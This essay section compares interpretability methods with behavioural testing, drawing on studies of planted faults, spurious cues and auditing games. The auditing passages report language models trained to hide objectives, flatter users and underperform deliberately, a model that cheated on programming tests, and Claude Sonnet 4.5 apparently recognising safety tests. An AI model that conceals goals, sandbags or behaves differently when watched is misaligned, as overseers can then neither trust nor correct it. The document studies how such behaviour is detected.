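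## What looking inside adds: the argument and the direct comparisons

Only someone with access to a network's activations can erase "harbour" from them and see whether the prediction changes. That does not mean that such experiments reveal anything ordinary testing would miss. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two models can give the same answers on every test and still differ inside.
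2. The difference can change their answers to inputs that nobody has tested.
3. Internal methods can detect the difference.
4. Therefore, internal methods can give knowledge about a model that testing does not.

### Agreement on the tests

"Every test" in premise 1 has to mean every test that people have run. If two models agreed on every possible input, they could not differ on an untested one, and premise 2 would be false.

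On this reading, premise 1 is true of any model with more possible inputs than people can try. Suppose a model approves or refuses loans based on ten yes-or-no facts about the applicant. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants, and someone tests 1,000 of them. The model could approve or refuse each of the other 24, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different rules fit the test results. Networks that follow different rules must differ inside.

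Such differences can matter in practice. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 image classifier. One fault made the network classify 95.8% of pictures as "bullfrog" when a certain smiley emoji was pasted onto them. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have revealed that anything was wrong.

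Other internal differences never affect a model's answers. Rotating a layer changes every unit but leaves the output the same for all inputs. These differences matter only to someone who wants to edit the network. For instance, the report's two ways of computing |a − b| from non-negative inputs share the unit ReLU(a − b), but switching it off at the input (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0 in one network and from 1 to −1 in the other. Premise 2 is therefore true of some internal differences and false of others, so researchers who find a difference still have to establish whether it affects the output.

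### The same gap, one step further in

A less obvious problem with premise 3 is that a label such as "airplane" describes a unit by the inputs that activate it, and so does a feature visualisation. Both are input-output explanations of a smaller function, whose output is the unit's activation instead of the network's answer. If 1,000 tests can't establish how a model treats the 24 remaining applicants, then 60,000 photographs can't establish how a unit responds to a new photograph. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) cites Freiesleben's similar conclusion that neither feature visualisation nor network dissection is enough to infer what a part of a network does for the whole.

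Weights do not have this limitation, because they determine a unit's response to every input. Anyone who reads the weights of a very small network can work out its answer to an untried input. In a large network the calculation is too long to do by hand, and the quickest way to do it is to run the network, which is another test. Reading the weights adds knowledge only if someone can find a shorter description of them that is still accurate. Researchers have done this for a few circuits, such as the curve detectors they rebuilt by hand.

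Interventions on units are also tests, and researchers can run them on only a limited number of inputs. But they can separate causes that always occur together in the available data. If every photograph of snow also shows mountains, testing the network on these photographs cannot establish which of the two it relies on. Researchers can find out by switching off a snow unit, provided that the unit responds only to snow.

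Premise 3 is therefore weak if "internal methods" means labelling units, and much stronger if it includes tracing connections and intervening on them.

### Who needs to know how a network works?

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that society can't safely rely on complex networks without understanding their functional organisation. By this they mean a network's working parts, what each part does, and how the parts together produce its behaviour. They describe most research on explanation as a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers match a particular method to a particular user and question. In their view, the answers never add up to an account of how the whole network works.

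Kästner and Crook recommend studying a trained network the way biologists study an organism: breaking a capacity into simpler ones, finding the parts responsible for each, and sometimes rebuilding the system to check the explanation. They connect this to the European Union's AI Act, which requires people who oversee high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and be able to intervene. Nobody can test every input, so they think overseers need to understand the mechanism to anticipate failures in new situations.

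In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza defends the same approach and argues that it can serve different people at different levels of detail. A developer might need to know about individual circuits, while a user might need only a summary of the main steps. Rabiza also notes that an account of the parts may be incomprehensible to people without technical training, may not reveal the overall algorithm the parts carry out, and leaves out errors that arise when software runs on particular hardware.

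Kästner and Crook reply to several objections. One is that a model such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain. They answer that patterns recur throughout a network, that software can do some of the work, and that a fairly abstract description may be enough. Another is that networks don't divide neatly into parts. They reply that the parts need not be single neurons, and that researchers can find out how far a given network divides only by trying to explain it. A third is that companies develop models faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook respond that findings about one model may also apply to the next.

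These replies give good reasons to attempt the project, but no evidence that it will predict failures. Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve-detecting circuit in GoogLeNet, which covers one simple capacity in the network's early layers. Rabiza discusses the same circuit and the features that Anthropic extracted from one layer of a small language model.

The opposing view is that many people have no use for a mechanism. Someone refused a loan wants to know which facts counted against them, what would have to change, or whether they have grounds to contest the decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations address these questions for any model, even one whose weights are secret. Kästner and Crook accept much of this. They call counterfactual explanations crucial to people's agency in a world of automated decisions, and they concede that the extra effort of studying mechanisms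 may be justified only when the stakes are high. Rabiza cites evidence from Ribeiro and colleagues that laypeople prefer explanations with a few weighted features.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If a lender's counterfactual explanation is that an extra €5,000 of income would have led to approval, the lender can check this by running the model once more, without looking at any hidden units. But an overseer who wants to know how the model will treat cases that haven't come up yet can't find out for certain even by running it a thousand times. Researchers have tested whether knowledge of the network's internals helps with that task mainly by planting faults and seeing who can find them.

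### Planted faults in image classifiers

The 12 faults in Casper and colleagues' classifier were of three types. A small patch, such as the emoji, triggered four of them, and a texture applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, triggered another four. The last four depended on an object that was naturally in the picture. A fork, for example, made the network classify the picture as a cicada about 31% of the time.

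The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a trigger patch. This was easier than looking for an unknown fault, because an engineer doing that would not have such pictures. Most of the methods still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that construct or assemble images without any examples of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the resulting images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the texture faults. The combination did slightly better than the best single method, but the difference could be due to chance.

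Feature visualisations in Fourier coordinates, as in the 2017 recipe, were among the least helpful. Visualisations of the output unit for the affected class were more helpful than visualisations of ten hidden units that strongly influenced it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across several units, and that pictures of many separate units contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

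One of the more successful methods uses an image generator to optimise a patch until it causes the wrong answer. This requires the network's weights, but it produces only an input that leads to a certain output, not a description of what happens in between. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of having access to a network than for the value of describing its units. It didn't test people who used only the network's outputs, so it can't establish how much the access helped. The planted faults were probably also easier to find than natural ones, because networks learn planted associations unusually strongly.

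### Cues that nobody suspected

An engineer checking a medical classifier usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained some models on data in which one class always came with an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

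They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were told about possible cues and some were not. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| What people saw | Sound model, cues not mentioned | Sound model, cues mentioned | Faulty model, cues not mentioned | Faulty model, cues mentioned |
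|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three kinds of explanation made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but no group's median fell below 3 unless its members knew which cues to look for. People who knew about the cues rejected the faulty model only when they had TCAV scores.

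The TCAV result is a limited success for an internal method. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag can test it more simply and directly by pasting it onto other X-rays and seeing whether the answers change, which is how the researchers decided which models were faulty. Like any test of chosen concepts, TCAV does not check for a concept that nobody thought to include. When Adebayo and colleagues left the tag off the list, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ detectably between faulty and sound models.

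Attribution maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not use it. Neither kind of explanation worked well for blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers tested for them. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a measure that can compare all kinds of explanation on this task.

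### An apple labelled "phone"

Kästner and Crook's best example of a weakness that internal study helped to explain comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a piece of paper with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted the mistake, and that an attribution map could only have highlighted the paper, not explained why it mattered.

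Examining the units also suggests which other inputs to test. If a unit for phones responds to the written word "phone", then labels for other things should cause similar mistakes. Anyone can check this with a pen and paper, and testing confirms it. But this is a single case without a comparison group, so it can't show that people who studied only CLIP's answers would have taken longer to reach the same generalisation.

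### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave badly in secret and another group tries to find out how. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known example, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the value of access to the model's internals from differences in skill, and people who know the answer can't play again. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

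Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. In each run, the auditor talked to a model, sometimes with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

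With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside its usual chat format. The second and third best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also needed no access to the target model's internals.

The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with stronger training against confessing, the rate fell by about 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was harmful overall, with a success rate of 22.3%,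 because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Internal tools helped with some models, though the averages obscure this. In one set of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in one run out of 16 by conversation, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that had no internal access. Sometimes an internal tool provided the right evidence and the auditor failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The benchmark measures a tool together with its user, and a more capable auditor might learn more from the same features.

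### When the model won't explain itself

A hidden behaviour may be easy to discover just by asking the model the right question, so a success with an internal tool may owe little to the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

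A separate language model saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without further information, and had to predict its decisions on other inputs. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much an internal tool can improve such predictions:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here X is the new input, Y is the model's answer to it, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. I is the mutual information, in nats, between Y and W for someone who already has X, D and V. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the predictor can run the model on X, they can get Y without the tool, so the gain is zero. The formula quantifies premises 2 and 3, that internal information is valuable to the extent that it bears on answers people can't already predict from tests.

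The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points:

| Information besides ten decisions | Model learned no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
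| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient attribution and the related method of relevance patching gave the largest improvements. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

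Both successful methods need the model's weights, but they produce input-output explanations, in the form of a score for each of the ten facts in the input. The predictions improved with access to the network's internals but not with descriptions of them. Zhong and colleagues investigated why. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but for about 2% or less with sparse-autoencoder features. The features mostly reflected which facts were present, which can be seen from the input itself.

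The last row of the table shows a program that uses no internal information. It searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as the best internal method when models gave false explanations, and about half as much otherwise. The advantage of looking inside also shrank as the number of example decisions grew. With only three, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when no truthful explanation was available.

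The rules were simple and the models had only 2 billion parameters. The sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools also came from research on the original model, so they may have lacked good features for the newly trained rule. Still, an automated search through 78 variations, including many that used features or hidden states, improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

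Training a model narrowly on one hidden behaviour tends to leave traces that are easy to read. A model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word internally even when it appears nowhere in the conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for puzzling behaviours that had arisen on their own.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was given a short program in which the function randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled it. An automated investigator found thousands of such explanations by editing prompts, at about $1–2 per investigation.

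The researchers then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. This predictor could also query the target model's activations up to five times with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than from reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools did not change it.

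The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. This result shows the weakness of premise 3 in practice. Reading activations reveals what a network represents, but prediction also requires knowing how the network uses those representations.

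Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because using them would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor had to predict, so their result leaves open what interventions can add. They also tested only behaviours whose causes they could check by editing the prompt. People most want internal tools for cases where no such edit exists, such as when they suspect that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Tools that fail in the checkable cases are hard to trust in these other cases, though they might still work better there.

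### Google DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

Results like these had already led one of the field's largest teams, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, to move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They announced the change in late 2025, and Nanda gave the reasons the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda said he had learned little from this, because he couldn't tell from a better score whether the method was useful. The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders worked well for suggesting hypotheses about behaviour that nobody understood. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple linear classifiers and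 steering did better.

A success by Anthropic also influenced him. In safety tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations for prompts that described a test with those for prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop responding as if it were being tested, so the researchers could use the tests again. The difference they subtracted was much like a simple concept vector, and the technique did not require a complete account of the network.

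The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a measurable task as a proxy for it. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with such a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's announcement, recommends trying prompting, steering, linear classifiers and reading a model's written reasoning first, and developing more complex methods only if these fail.

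Steering and linear classifiers both work on activations, so the new approach still goes beyond input-output explanations. But the team no longer expects to reach a nearly complete understanding. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its results within ten years. This is a fair point about basic research, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular set of features is correct, which is what the practical tasks are for.

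Nanda's claim that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses is the main remaining argument for methods that describe a network's internals without testing them. There is some evidence against a related claim about natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and in every case a language model could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are few, and a cause is easier to guess once someone has shown that it can be found. Still, the results suggest that a fair test of hypothesis generation would need a comparison with people or models who try to think of the cause without looking inside.

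### The two kinds of explanation compared

The table describes typical methods of each kind. Gradient attribution falls between them.

| | Input-output explanations | Internal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually only the ability to run the model | Activations or weights |
| Scope | Usually one decision | Usually one unit, direction or circuit across many inputs |
| Vocabulary | Pixels, words or other input features; sometimes concepts that the user supplies | Constructed images, concept labels, written descriptions, or connections between parts |
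| Cost | From one extra run to thousands per decision; little knowledge of the network required | Labelled data, trained dictionaries or many interventions for each network; specialists' time |
| Main failure | Leaves open how the model treats inputs that nobody has tried | Gives a plausible account of a part without establishing how the network uses it |
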